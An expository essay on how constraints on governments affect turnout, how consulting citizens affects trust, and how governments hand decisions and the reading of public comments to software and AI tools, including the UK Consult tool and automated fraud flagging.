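In the countries hit hardest by the crisis, turnout fell less among the highly educated (7 points) than among everyone else (8.5 points). The convergence in turnout between education groups is an estimate that accounts for income, unemployment, interest in politics and other influences. Even then, part of it arises because the estimates imply that the least educated were slightly more likely to vote where constraint was greater. Häusermann and colleagues note that protest parties, which tend to play down such constraints, appeal more to less educated voters.

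The timing only partly fits this explanation. The pattern was absent in 2006, weak in 2008 and clearest in 2010. In 2012 it was no longer statistically significant, although bailout conditions remained in force and bond interest rates were at their highest. Educated voters may have found new parties to support by then, or the 2010 pattern may have been partly due to the shock of the crisis itself.

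The most useful result for the wider question is about external efficacy, people's belief that politics responds to them. The table shows predicted efficacy scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Least constrained governments | Most constrained governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less educated people | 4.57 | 3.06 |
| More educated people | 4.98 | 2.75 |

Educated people usually have more confidence than others that politicians will listen to them. Where governments had the least freedom of action, educated people had less confidence than others, and their satisfaction with democracy followed the same pattern. The comparison is between countries at opposite extremes, which also differed in many other ways. Still, economic hardship alone seems unlikely to explain why the difference in confidence between these countries was largest among educated people, since they suffered least from it.

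### Turnout under EU intervention

Deficits and high interest rates limit a government's choices, but they also come with recessions. Turnbull-Dugarte's *Why vote when you cannot choose?* (2020) examines a more specific constraint, the economic policies that EU institutions imposed during the euro crisis. It compares Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy with ten other Western European countries. The first three had signed bailout agreements, Spain later signed one for its banks, and Italy had no formal agreement but adopted cuts and reforms that the European Central Bank had demanded.

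Official turnout figures provided the first test. Turnout was falling in many countries anyway, so Turnbull-Dugarte used a difference-in-differences design:

effect = (change in the five countries) − (change in the other ten)

The two groups of countries had not differed significantly before the intervention. Afterwards, turnout fell by 5.7 points in the five countries that experienced it, a drop that did not occur in the others. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, the difference between their changes in turnout is the effect of intervention.

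The second test used about 114,000 answers to the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2017. After allowing for age, education, income, work and political interest, people in countries under intervention were 5 percentage points less likely to say they had voted. Also allowing for the budget deficit or the change in unemployment did not change this figure.

Turnbull-Dugarte also found that turnout fell significantly only among people with more than eleven years of education, and only among those on the left and in the centre. He took this as evidence that lack of choice was the cause, because educated people were more likely to understand the conditions, and people on the right were less likely to mind them, since the EU wanted spending cuts and weaker job protection.

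But a significant fall in turnout in one group and not in another does not establish that the groups differ, because the second estimate may just be less precise. Turnbull-Dugarte tested the differences directly and found no significant difference by education or left-right position, but a significantly larger fall among people who followed politics closely. Steiner's British results also suggest a larger fall on the left but are just as uncertain, so the idea that constraint mainly discourages the left is plausible but unproven.

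Even a firm difference in turnout between left-wing and right-wing voters would have another possible explanation. Socialist parties were in power in Greece, Portugal and Spain when the cuts began. Their supporters may have stayed at home to punish a party that had let them down, rather than because they thought the next government would have no choice.

The overall fall of about 5 points is more secure, though it has weaknesses too:

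- There were only five countries under intervention, and they all entered it within about two years. Over 100,000 survey answers do not make up for this, because everyone in a country experienced the same intervention. The result does survive the removal of any one of the five.
- People overstate how often they vote, and 84 per cent of the sample said they had done so. Turnbull-Dugarte found that this exaggeration was unrelated to intervention, and the official figures show a similar fall.
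- The survey asks about the last general election, which may have come before the intervention. Greeks interviewed in 2011 had last voted in one in October 2009, months before the first bailout.
- These countries were also in a deep slump. A control for the yearly change in unemployment does not capture the effect of living with very high unemployment for years.

The most serious problem is that EU institutions intervened because these economies were in a slump, so no country lost choice without also suffering hardship. Dominik Schraff and Frank Schimmelfennig compared each bailed-out country with a weighted average of others that had resembled it before the crisis, and they also found that bailouts lowered turnout. This makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot fully separate the effects of a bailout's conditions from those of the crisis that led to it.

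Greece's two elections in 2015 offer limited evidence that people vote less when governments have less choice. Turnout was 63 per cent in January, when Syriza promised to end austerity, and 56 per cent in September, after it had accepted a new loan agreement. The economy was very bad at both elections, but by September voters had much less reason to expect a change of policy. September was also the third vote in eight months, counting the July referendum, and some people may have been tired of voting.

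### Technocrats in the cabinet

Outside lenders restrict what ministers can do. Parties can also give ministries to people who belong to no party, which breaks the link between voters and government at a different point. Angelucci and colleagues tested whether this lowers turnout in 371 general elections held in 20 Western European countries between 1945 and 2022. For each election, they calculated the share of ministries that non-party ministers held in the last cabinet before the vote.

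Each additional percentage point in the share of technocrats in the cabinet was associated with turnout 0.034 points lower. Moving from no technocrats to a cabinet made up entirely of them would therefore lower turnout by 3.4 points, or by 2.7 when each country is compared only with itself. Both estimates are statistically significant.

Such a move is extremely rare, however. On average, technocrats held 7.12 per cent of ministries:

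7.12 × 0.034 ≈ 0.24 percentage points

The same model contains a time trend, which captures whatever else was gradually lowering turnout. It amounts to 0.197 points a year:

40 × 0.197 ≈ 7.9 percentage points

Over forty years, the unexplained decline is more than thirty times as large as the effect of an average number of technocrats. The trend is uncertain, because it is not significant in the model that compares each country only with itself. But that model also includes the age of each democracy, which rises by one every year just as the date does, so it cannot separate their effects. Together, the estimates for date and age still imply a fall of about 0.17 points a year.

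In Italy, technocrats held about a third of the posts in Mario Draghi's cabinet. By these estimates, that would account for a little over one point of the nine-point fall in turnout between the 2018 and 2022 elections.

Technocrats may not have caused even this small drop in turnout. Parties appoint them during economic crises and when voters are deserting the established parties, and both could lower turnout on their own. Angelucci and colleagues found no significant effect in the first decades after the war. The effect appeared in the late 1980s and was greatest after 2008. This timing fits Mair's account of growing outside pressure, but also the simpler explanation that recent technocrats have governed in bad times. The model controls for economic growth in the year before each election, but not for how angry people already were.

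The study also measured EU intervention, and the result does not support Turnbull-Dugarte. Turnout was slightly higher under intervention, but the difference could well be due to chance. This is weak evidence against him, because only about five of the 371 elections took place under a formal bailout agreement. But two other results fit the general theory poorly. If people vote in order to choose, turnout should be higher when an election is more likely to decide who will govern and when parties are further apart, yet the study found no significant increase in either case.

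### Rival explanations

Filip Kostelka and André Blais attribute most of the worldwide decline in turnout to generational change and more frequent elections rather than to constraints on governments. People who grew up in comfortable times are less inclined to vote than their parents were, so turnout falls as they replace older voters. Many countries have also added direct elections for regional assemblies, presidents and the European Parliament, and people vote less when they are asked to vote more often, even in the elections that matter most.

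These causes explain the long decline much better than the drop in turnout during the euro crisis, because a country cannot replace enough of its voters in four years to lower turnout by 5 points. Bailouts explain the crisis drop better, but they cannot explain a decline that began decades earlier and affected countries that never needed one. Foreign ownership might have contributed to both. Marshall and Fisher found similar effects when they added it to an older model based on generations, but their predictions for individual countries were weak, which is a reason to attribute more of the long decline to generational change.

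Evidence on whether people who see the EU as influential vote less is inconsistent. According to Turnbull-Dugarte's summary, Le Gall found in a 2009 survey that people who thought the EU had a major influence on their country were less likely to vote in national elections, but the link did not appear consistently in 2014. One would expect a stronger link in 2014, since by then the EU had spent four years setting conditions for national budgets and voters had heard a great deal about it.

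Voters who think a government cannot control the economy may judge it on something else instead of staying at home. Hellwig and Samuels (2007), in *Voting in open economies*, used elections in 75 countries over 27 years and found that economic performance had less influence on support for the government where the economy was more open, possibly because voters excused politicians for things beyond their control. But Schneider and Thomson found that voters in open economies were, if anything, harsher about broken promises, so they had not stopped holding governments to account. Other research by Hellwig suggests that people who see the government as economically weak give more weight to non-economic issues. A voter who has given up on changing economic policy may still care strongly about immigration or abortion, and parties have good reason to campaign on what they can still change.

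### Elections to the European Parliament

Turnout in European Parliament elections fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to 43 per cent in 2009, when it should have risen if people vote in proportion to an institution's power. When voters first elected the Parliament directly in 1979, it could do little more than give opinions on most laws. Treaties between 1987 and 2009 made it an equal partner of national governments in most EU legislation.

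Part of this fall reflects a change in who could vote. Several of the countries that joined from 2004 had very low turnout, and voting had been compulsory in a larger share of the original members. But turnout also fell within long-standing members such as Germany, where it dropped from 66 per cent in 1979 to 43 per cent in 2004.

A defender of the theory could reply that legislative power is the wrong measure, because European elections do not choose a government. In 2014 the main European parties tried to change this by naming candidates for president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, but turnout stayed at about 43 per cent. Although the Parliament had gained no important new powers by 2019, turnout rose to 51 per cent that year and was about the same in 2024. Brexit and climate change had probably given people more to argue about.

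Turnout therefore seems to depend less on how much power an institution has than on whether people notice it and whether parties fight over it. Either *D* or mobilisation could explain this. A government could also lose a good deal of power without turnout falling much, as long as the campaign still felt important.

### Protest instead of voting

Falling turnout would be less worrying if people who stopped voting were putting pressure on governments in other ways. Kostelka and Blais's generational explanation allows for this, since younger people increasingly see protest and similar activities as more effective than voting. Someone who thinks every possible government will sign the same agreement might reasonably prefer to protest, which can at least make signing it politically harder.

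Spain offers some evidence of how protest relates to voting. In May 2011, demonstrators known as the *indignados* occupied city squares under the slogan "they don't represent us". Turnout in local elections a week later was about two points higher than four years earlier. But in the general election that November, when both main parties accepted the need for austerity, turnout was lower than in 2008. In 2014, activists and academics close to the movement founded a party, Podemos, which won a fifth of the vote the following year. Some protesters may have given up on elections in 2011, but many evidently returned to voting once there was a party they wanted to support.

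Protest is also a poor replacement for voting because fewer people do it. Protesters tend to be interested in politics already, and surveys generally find that they are more likely to vote than people who don't protest. An unemployed person who stops voting because nothing seems to change is unlikely to start attending marches. So when turnout falls, governments may hear more from the people who were already most active and less from everyone else.

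## Being consulted without having influence

Governments also ask people for their views between elections, through written consultations, public hearings and citizens' assemblies. They usually promise only to listen. Psychologists call the chance to state one's view "voice", whether or not it changes the decision. In some experiments, people given voice think a decision is fairer even when their views change nothing, but in others they end up more resentful than people who weren't asked.

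### When being heard is enough

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published the classic experiment in 1990. An experimenter set 179 students a target for how much of a task to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

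The students valued speaking even after the decision had been made, so influence was not their only reason for wanting a voice. The usual explanation is that people take being listened to as a sign of respect. Influence still mattered, since speaking before the decision helped more, and the students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of having a voice.

People may not need to speak to think a procedure is fair. In *Action or opportunity*, a thesis experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students thought a procedure was, but actually speaking did not. However, students were more likely to speak if they thought it would do some good. If a government ignores what people say in consultations, fewer people might therefore respond to them.

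### When voice backfires

Robert Folger and his colleagues described the opposite reaction, the frustration effect, in 1979. In their experiments, having a say could make people feel worse about an unequal reward once they learned that someone else also thought it unfair.

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes a later game with a similar result. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse had a player who was secretly working with them divide $20 with a participant, always keeping $17. Participants who could say something before the division were less satisfied, and rated the other player as less fair, than those who could not.

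Stacy Ulbig's *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008) studied the question using survey data on attitudes toward government. People's feeling that they had a say was associated with greater trust only if they also felt that their say had some influence. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who already trust a government may assume that it listens to them.

The conflicting results make more sense in light of what people knew about the decision and the person making it.

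| | Voice is more likely to help | Voice is more likely to backfire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of decisions | One | Several, with the same bad result |
| Decision-maker | Seems neutral | Gains by ignoring people |
| What people learn about their input | Little | That it made no difference |
| What others think of the result | Unknown | That it is unfair |

No experiment varied all four conditions, so their relative importance is uncertain. But government consultations often have more in common with the right-hand column. The same government consults people many times and has aims of its own, and campaigners and journalists have strong reasons to publicise advice that it ignored. Sometimes people can see this for themselves, as when Greek voters rejected the lenders' offer and their government accepted new loan terms eight days later.

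Governments can reduce the damage by explaining their decisions. Bies reports in *Beyond 'Voice'* that a decision-maker's justification affects how fair people think a decision is, separately from whether they had a voice.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban renewal programmes, was more interested in whether people had power than in whether they felt fairly treated. Her article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) arranged participation on eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and "therapy", in which officials try to change people instead of policy. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein called all three tokenism. People can make officials act only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

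The ladder is useful for distinguishing being surveyed from sharing power. But it ranks arrangements by who formally decides, so a consultation that led to a bill being rewritten gets the same rank as one that nobody read. It also does not account for who takes part. A residents' group with full control over planning would be on the top rung even if it used that control to keep poorer people out of the area.

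### Assemblies whose advice is adopted or rejected

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people who hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Political scientists call such bodies, large or small, minipublics. They are almost always advisory, which makes them a form of what Arnstein called tokenism, but governments sometimes follow their advice.

Van Dijk and Lefevere tested how much this matters to people who did not take part. In the summer of 2020, 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, read invented newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, the government consulted an assembly of 50 randomly chosen citizens, who recommended two measures, and then adopted both, one or neither. In the comparison version, the government made the decision alone after internal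 discussion. The table shows how far an assembly changed people's views, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Government adopted both measures | Government adopted neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | No clear effect | −0.24 |

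Rejecting an assembly's advice did about as much harm as adopting it did good, but only rejection affected general trust. Even people who liked the government's alternative measures thought the process was less fair than if there had been no assembly.

When the government adopted only one of the two measures, support was also lower than without an assembly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points. Van Dijk and Lefevere had not predicted this result and treat it cautiously. It matters because partial adoption is common. They cite OECD figures on 55 minipublics, in which governments carried out all the recommendations in about four cases in ten and only some in five in ten. In a Spanish study of 39 participatory processes of various kinds, the figures were one in ten and eight in ten.

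These effects may differ outside an experiment. The online panel overrepresented older, educated and politically interested people, and participants answered straight after reading. Many real voters never hear that an assembly took place. A real assembly may also make dozens of recommendations, which lets a government advertise those it accepted. Van Dijk and Lefevere did not test whether a good explanation would have made rejection more acceptable.

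Governments cannot easily avoid the problem by promising to follow an assembly's advice. Bächtiger reports in *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* that in experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, most people were very reluctant to give minipublics binding power. Citizens seem to want governments to be free to reject an assembly's advice, but they also seem to think less of governments that do.

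### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

France has run the most closely studied test of such a promise. In late 2018 the *gilets jaunes*, or yellow vests, began protesting against a planned rise in the carbon tax and other measures that they thought unfair to the poor. President Emmanuel Macron responded with a national debate, and in April 2019 he announced an assembly of 150 randomly chosen citizens, the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its task was to propose ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), whose team observed the sessions, report in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* that the Convention took nine months and cost €6.7 million.

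Macron promised that the Convention's proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to Parliament or directly into regulations. *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), by the French think tank Terra Nova, describes the promise as covering only the most fully worked-out proposals. The Convention had lawyers to help turn its ideas into legal text.

In June 2020 the members approved 149 measures, most by very large majorities. A week later Macron accepted 146 and rejected three: a 4 per cent tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He had not mentioned vetoes in his original promise. The government then rewrote many of the other proposals for a climate bill, to which members of the National Assembly proposed over 7,000 amendments. Macron also failed to get enough support in Parliament for the one referendum he had agreed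 to, on adding environmental protection to Article 1 of the constitution.

Estimates of the Convention's influence differ by source. Natura Sciences (2021), a French environmental news site, reported the government's own figures. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) counted what had survived by the time of the bill. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) examined the Convention's influence several years later.

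| Count | Unchanged | Modified | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government, early 2021 | 75 measures "implemented" and 71 under way, with no separate count of changes | | 3 vetoed |
| Courant, 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% rejected |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Some of the difference is due to time, since later governments could return to ideas left out of the bill. But much also depends on what counts as "modified". The Convention wanted to make "ecocide", or severe environmental destruction, a serious crime, but the government proposed a lesser offence, which could be counted as either a modified version of the proposal or a rejection of it. The government itself estimated that the draft bill's measures would achieve between half and two thirds of the emissions target, and an official advisory council thought even this too optimistic.

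The most recent count is still good evidence of influence, because some of the recommendations were not part of established political debate before the Convention. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government was more responsive to detailed proposals and preferred incentives to regulation. Members could most easily affect policy when they asked for something the government did not mind doing.

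In February 2021 the members met again to grade the government's follow-up out of 10. They gave it an average of 3.3, and 2.5 for how far it would help France reach the target fairly. About 20 of the 96 valid votes behind the 3.3 average were zeros, and Giraudet and colleagues suspect that some members gave zeros on every question as a protest. Without the zeros, the average would still have been only about 4.2.

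Yet the same members gave the Convention 6.0 for its contribution to fighting climate change, and 7.6 to the idea that citizens' assemblies can improve democracy. Their anger with the government did not turn them against assemblies. But people who have given up nine months of weekends to an assembly have strong reasons to value it, and those who had lost faith may not have come back to vote.

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the Convention created consensus among its members but failed to win much support outside. Members tended to see the public as a possible obstacle to a coherent plan, and they voted against putting most of their measures to a referendum. According to Courant, some later regretted this. A referendum would have been riskier, but the government would have found it harder to weaken a measure that millions of people had voted for.

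### Comments written by machines

Anyone can respond to a written consultation, so it is easier to manipulate than an assembly whose organisers know who is attending. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted millions in favour of repeal, and one college student used software to submit millions against it. The fake comments probably did not change the decision, since the commission's majority had proposed repeal before the comments arrived and later approved it.

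Much of that campaign was detectable because the comments repeated the same phrases. AI language models remove this clue by writing every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people he asked to pick out the machine-written ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the officials and withdrew his comments, so they had no effect on the decision.

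A flood of convincing fake comments can also harm a consultation without persuading anyone, because officials who cannot tell which comments are real have a good excuse to ignore all of them.

### Comments read by machines

Governments have begun to use AI to read what people send them. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Consult tool uses a language model to list common themes in the answers to each question. Officials can edit the list, and the tool then assigns themes to every response.

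Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report the tool's first live test, by the team that built it. The Scottish Government had asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* records answers from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Six officials checked the themes that Consult had assigned and corrected them where necessary. The team then measured agreement with an F1 score:

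F1 = 2 × correct themes / (2 × correct themes + wrong themes + missed themes)

If Consult finds themes A and B in a response and the official finds A, B and C, Consult has got two themes right and missed one, so its score is 4/5, or 0.8. The average was 0.76, and officials changed nothing in 60 per cent of responses. In an earlier test, two human reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other. Consult's average is a good result, but the officials saw its answer before giving their own, and half their checks took 23 seconds or less. They may have accepted some themes they would not have chosen themselves.

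Officials added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. Officials used the label "Other", for a point outside the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added this label, they removed one saying that the person had given no reason. Some of these changes were mistakes by the officials, and others marked negative comments that fitted nowhere else. Even so, Consult was weakest at identifying unexpected arguments, which are often the most useful thing a consultation can produce.

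Makinson and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of themes, which changed little overall. On one question, however, the top two themes switched places. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, while the officials counted A 250 times and B 329 times. About 80 machine-written comments would have been enough to close the gap in the officials' count. Ranking themes by frequency also makes a consultation rather like a vote, although the people who reply are not a representative sample, and one person who spots a flaw in a draft law may be more useful than 300 who repeat a slogan.

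### What the Scottish answers changed

The Scottish Government did change its plans after consulting on them. It had grouped procedures by risk and invasiveness, but respondents found this unhelpful, so it regrouped them by how best to reduce the risk. It also explained what "supervision" by a health professional would mean, after people complained that this was unclear.

On other points the government overrode most respondents. They strongly supported requiring a practitioner's licence even in regulated clinics, but the government thought this would duplicate existing checks. Most also opposed licensing vehicles for mobile treatments, but the government left this to local councils because of the needs of islands and rural areas. It explained each decision, and the research on justification suggests people will have appreciated that. Officials also met businesses and professional bodies,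 so nobody can say how much of the change came from the responses that Consult sorted.

The tool was next used on a large scale in a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* reports more than 50,000 responses in the spring of 2025. According to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025), sorting them with Consult cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can hardly have read them all. The government reported that Consult's results matched those of at least one of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups matched each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured Consult, because it could match either group, while the groups could match only each other.

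The government credited Consult with speeding up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but the published figures do not show that the consultation responses changed the decision.

Members of the public seem fairly relaxed about the tool. FutureScot's *New poll shows public in favour of AI ‘Consult’ tool* describes a survey of 144 people by Nesta, an innovation charity. Most were comfortable with the tool because it did a small part of the work, had human oversight and made no decisions. This reassurance may not last, because the Scottish officials hoped to check only a share of the responses once they had more confidence in the tool, and the guidance page *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for a full rollout across government.

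### AI companies that ask the public

AI companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules but kept its own rules for its products. The next year it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

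In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and changed some passages that people disagreed with. In both cases public input had a traceable effect, which is not true of many government consultations. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to accept, and participants could not hold them to the result, so Arnstein would have put both exercises on the consultation rung.

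### Would people join a discussion run by AI?

AI could also make citizens' assemblies cheaper to run, for instance by summarising arguments or guiding the discussion, but it might discourage people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a discussion supported by AI than one run by humans and expected it to be of lower quality. This "AI penalty" was largest among people already sceptical about AI's role in society. An AI-supported assembly on AI policy could therefore lose the people whose objections it most needs to hear.

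Few participants in the German study had tried such a discussion, and people who have tried one can react differently. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that people in small British discussion groups tended to prefer group statements written by an AI system to those written by human mediators. The German result is therefore better evidence about who would accept an invitation than about how they would feel afterwards.

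## How public decisions are handed to automated systems

The Consult tool sorts what people tell the British government but leaves decisions to officials. Elsewhere in government, software has made decisions for decades. Automated decision-making means using software, from fixed rules to AI models, to make or largely determine decisions about people or policy. It started with routine matters such as benefits and speeding fines, where an agency must apply the same law to a huge number of cases.

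### A student grant in three stages

Until the mid-1960s, a Dutch student who wanted a grant had to convince an official. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how much freedom these officials had. Officials judged whether applicants were gifted enough and poor enough, and could have to guess the income of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. But officials also knew their applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. Political scientists call this a street-level bureaucracy, because the staff who deal with the public in effect make policy through their decisions on individual cases.

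Officials first used computers to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it, so officials had less and less to decide. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each student grant, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy.

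From about 1996 the typists began to disappear too. Students entered their own details, and the agency could take income figures from the tax authority. In this last stage, the system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless someone complains. Discretion now belongs to the software designers and the lawyers who work with them, who decide what a vague term in the law means and which databases to connect. They can get it wrong, as when a court rejected how they had coded the rules on travel expenses.

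Automation helped students because officials no longer looked out of the window to see who had come by car, but it also removed the official who could make an exception. The Netherlands made the same change to speeding fines in 1990. Before then, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver showed that a road sign had been missing, but the automated system did not allow this.

Automation moved discretion over individual grants from officials who met applicants to designers who did not. Elected politicians had never decided individual grants, so they did not lose that power. But a designer's reading of the law has more effect than an official's, because it applies to every applicant at once. That is close to writing the law, which is why Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to review such systems and agencies to publish their decision trees. Dutch politicians had approved the legislation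 and the budgets, but they never openly debated whether the change was a good idea.

### When nobody writes the rule

A published decision tree lets a student see why she was refused, but many newer systems have no such tree. Developers give a learning algorithm thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's predictions fit those outcomes. The model then gives each new claimant a score. A late form and a recent change of address may together count as suspicious even though nobody decided that they should, and publishing the model's numbers would explain little to the claimant.

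Officials can delegate more to AI agents, which are language models that can use other software and work through a task in several steps. An official could tell an agent in plain English to check whether a claimant still qualifies. The agent might then choose which records to look up, what to ask the claimant and whether to recommend stopping payment. It could take account of something no designer had foreseen, such as the missing road sign, so agents bring back some of the flexibility of the old grants office. But two similar claimants may get different answers, and the answers may change when the supplier updates the model.

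People still make political choices when they build these systems, though the choices may look technical. One is the choice of target variable, which is what the model predicts. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted future health costs as a stand-in for illness. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients picked from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In a benefits agency, the equivalent choice is whether to predict proven fraud or any overpayment, including honest mistakes.

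The training data reflect earlier choices about whom to investigate. An agency knows about fraud only where its inspectors have looked, so if they mostly investigated single mothers, a model may learn to treat single mothers as a fraud risk.

Contracts can also determine whether officials may inspect a model, keep records of its output or refuse an update. If a supplier has no duty to give a department information about a system, the minister may be unable to explain it to parliament. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, warns of a clash in American law between the rules for making regulations, which emphasise transparency, and the rules for buying software, which emphasise speed and often involve no thorough audit.

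### One million claimants

The most consequential choice may be the threshold score above which an agency flags someone. Suppose an agency pays benefits to one million people, of whom 2 per cent, or 20,000, are committing fraud, and a model scores everyone. A looser threshold catches 80 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claimants. A stricter one catches 50 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent.

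| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty people flagged | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Guilty people missed | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | 49,000 | 9,800 |
| Innocent share of those flagged | 75% | 49% |

Under the looser threshold, three out of four people flagged have done nothing wrong, even though the model correctly classifies 95 per cent of honest claimants. This is because honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones 49 to 1.

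Moving from the stricter to the looser threshold catches 6,000 more guilty people and flags 39,200 more innocent ones. Let *M* be the harm of missing one fraud and *F* the harm of one false alarm. The looser threshold is better if

6,000 × *M* > 39,200 × *F*, so *M*/*F* > 6.5

Suppose a missed fraud costs taxpayers £3,000. If a flag leads only to a letter asking for a payslip, the harm to an honest claimant might be £50 in time and worry. *M*/*F* is then 60, so the looser threshold is clearly better. If the agency stops payments while it investigates, the harm might be £1,000. The ratio falls to 3, so the stricter threshold is better.

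A statistician can calculate both columns of the table but cannot say which is right, because that depends on how much hardship for honest claimants is acceptable to save public money. A parliament could debate this as it debates a tax, but in practice a project team may settle it in a meeting, perhaps by working backwards from how many cases the investigators can handle.

### Why a human reviewer may not restore judgment

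Agencies often say that a flag is only a suggestion and that an official makes the decision. The threshold would matter much less if officials could reliably tell the 49,000 from the 16,000.

The first obstacle is time. Fifty reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year, would have about 74 minutes per case under the looser threshold and four hours under the stricter one. If the agency ran the model every month and flagged as many people each time, the 74 minutes would fall to six.

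Reviewers may also trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Among the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, it fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

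An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in 2025, had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This finding weakens the case for policies that rely on human oversight to catch discrimination.

However, people may not defer to machines more than they defer to other advisers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. They found no evidence that participants followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. These results are evidence against a special faith in computers, but they do not show that reviewers notice errors, as the agency needs them to.

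In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a family's risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong, although overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had details of the allegation and could look up the family's history, so they had grounds to disagree. A benefits reviewer who sees only a score and the data behind it has much less to go on. Earlier research cited by Bovens and Zouridis is consistent with this. Officials made most of their errors where an expert system gave them incomplete support, because they relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level office, where officials are only partly in charge, may be the worst of their three stages.

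An agency can also make it more work to disagree with an automated system than to agree with it. The US housing department tested SweetREX, an AI tool that proposes regulations to cut. According to documents described by FedScoop, reviewers were to treat the proposed cuts as "the default case". Reviewers who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet, while those who agreed could apparently move on.

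### Albania's AI minister

Governments have begun to use AI for decisions at a much higher level than individual benefit claims, though they tend to announce more than the systems actually do. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts and make them entirely free of corruption.

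Diella was already helping people find services and obtain documents on the government's website. The state's information-technology agency first built it as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). When Rama made his announcement, the ministry or agency making a purchase still awarded the contract under the law.

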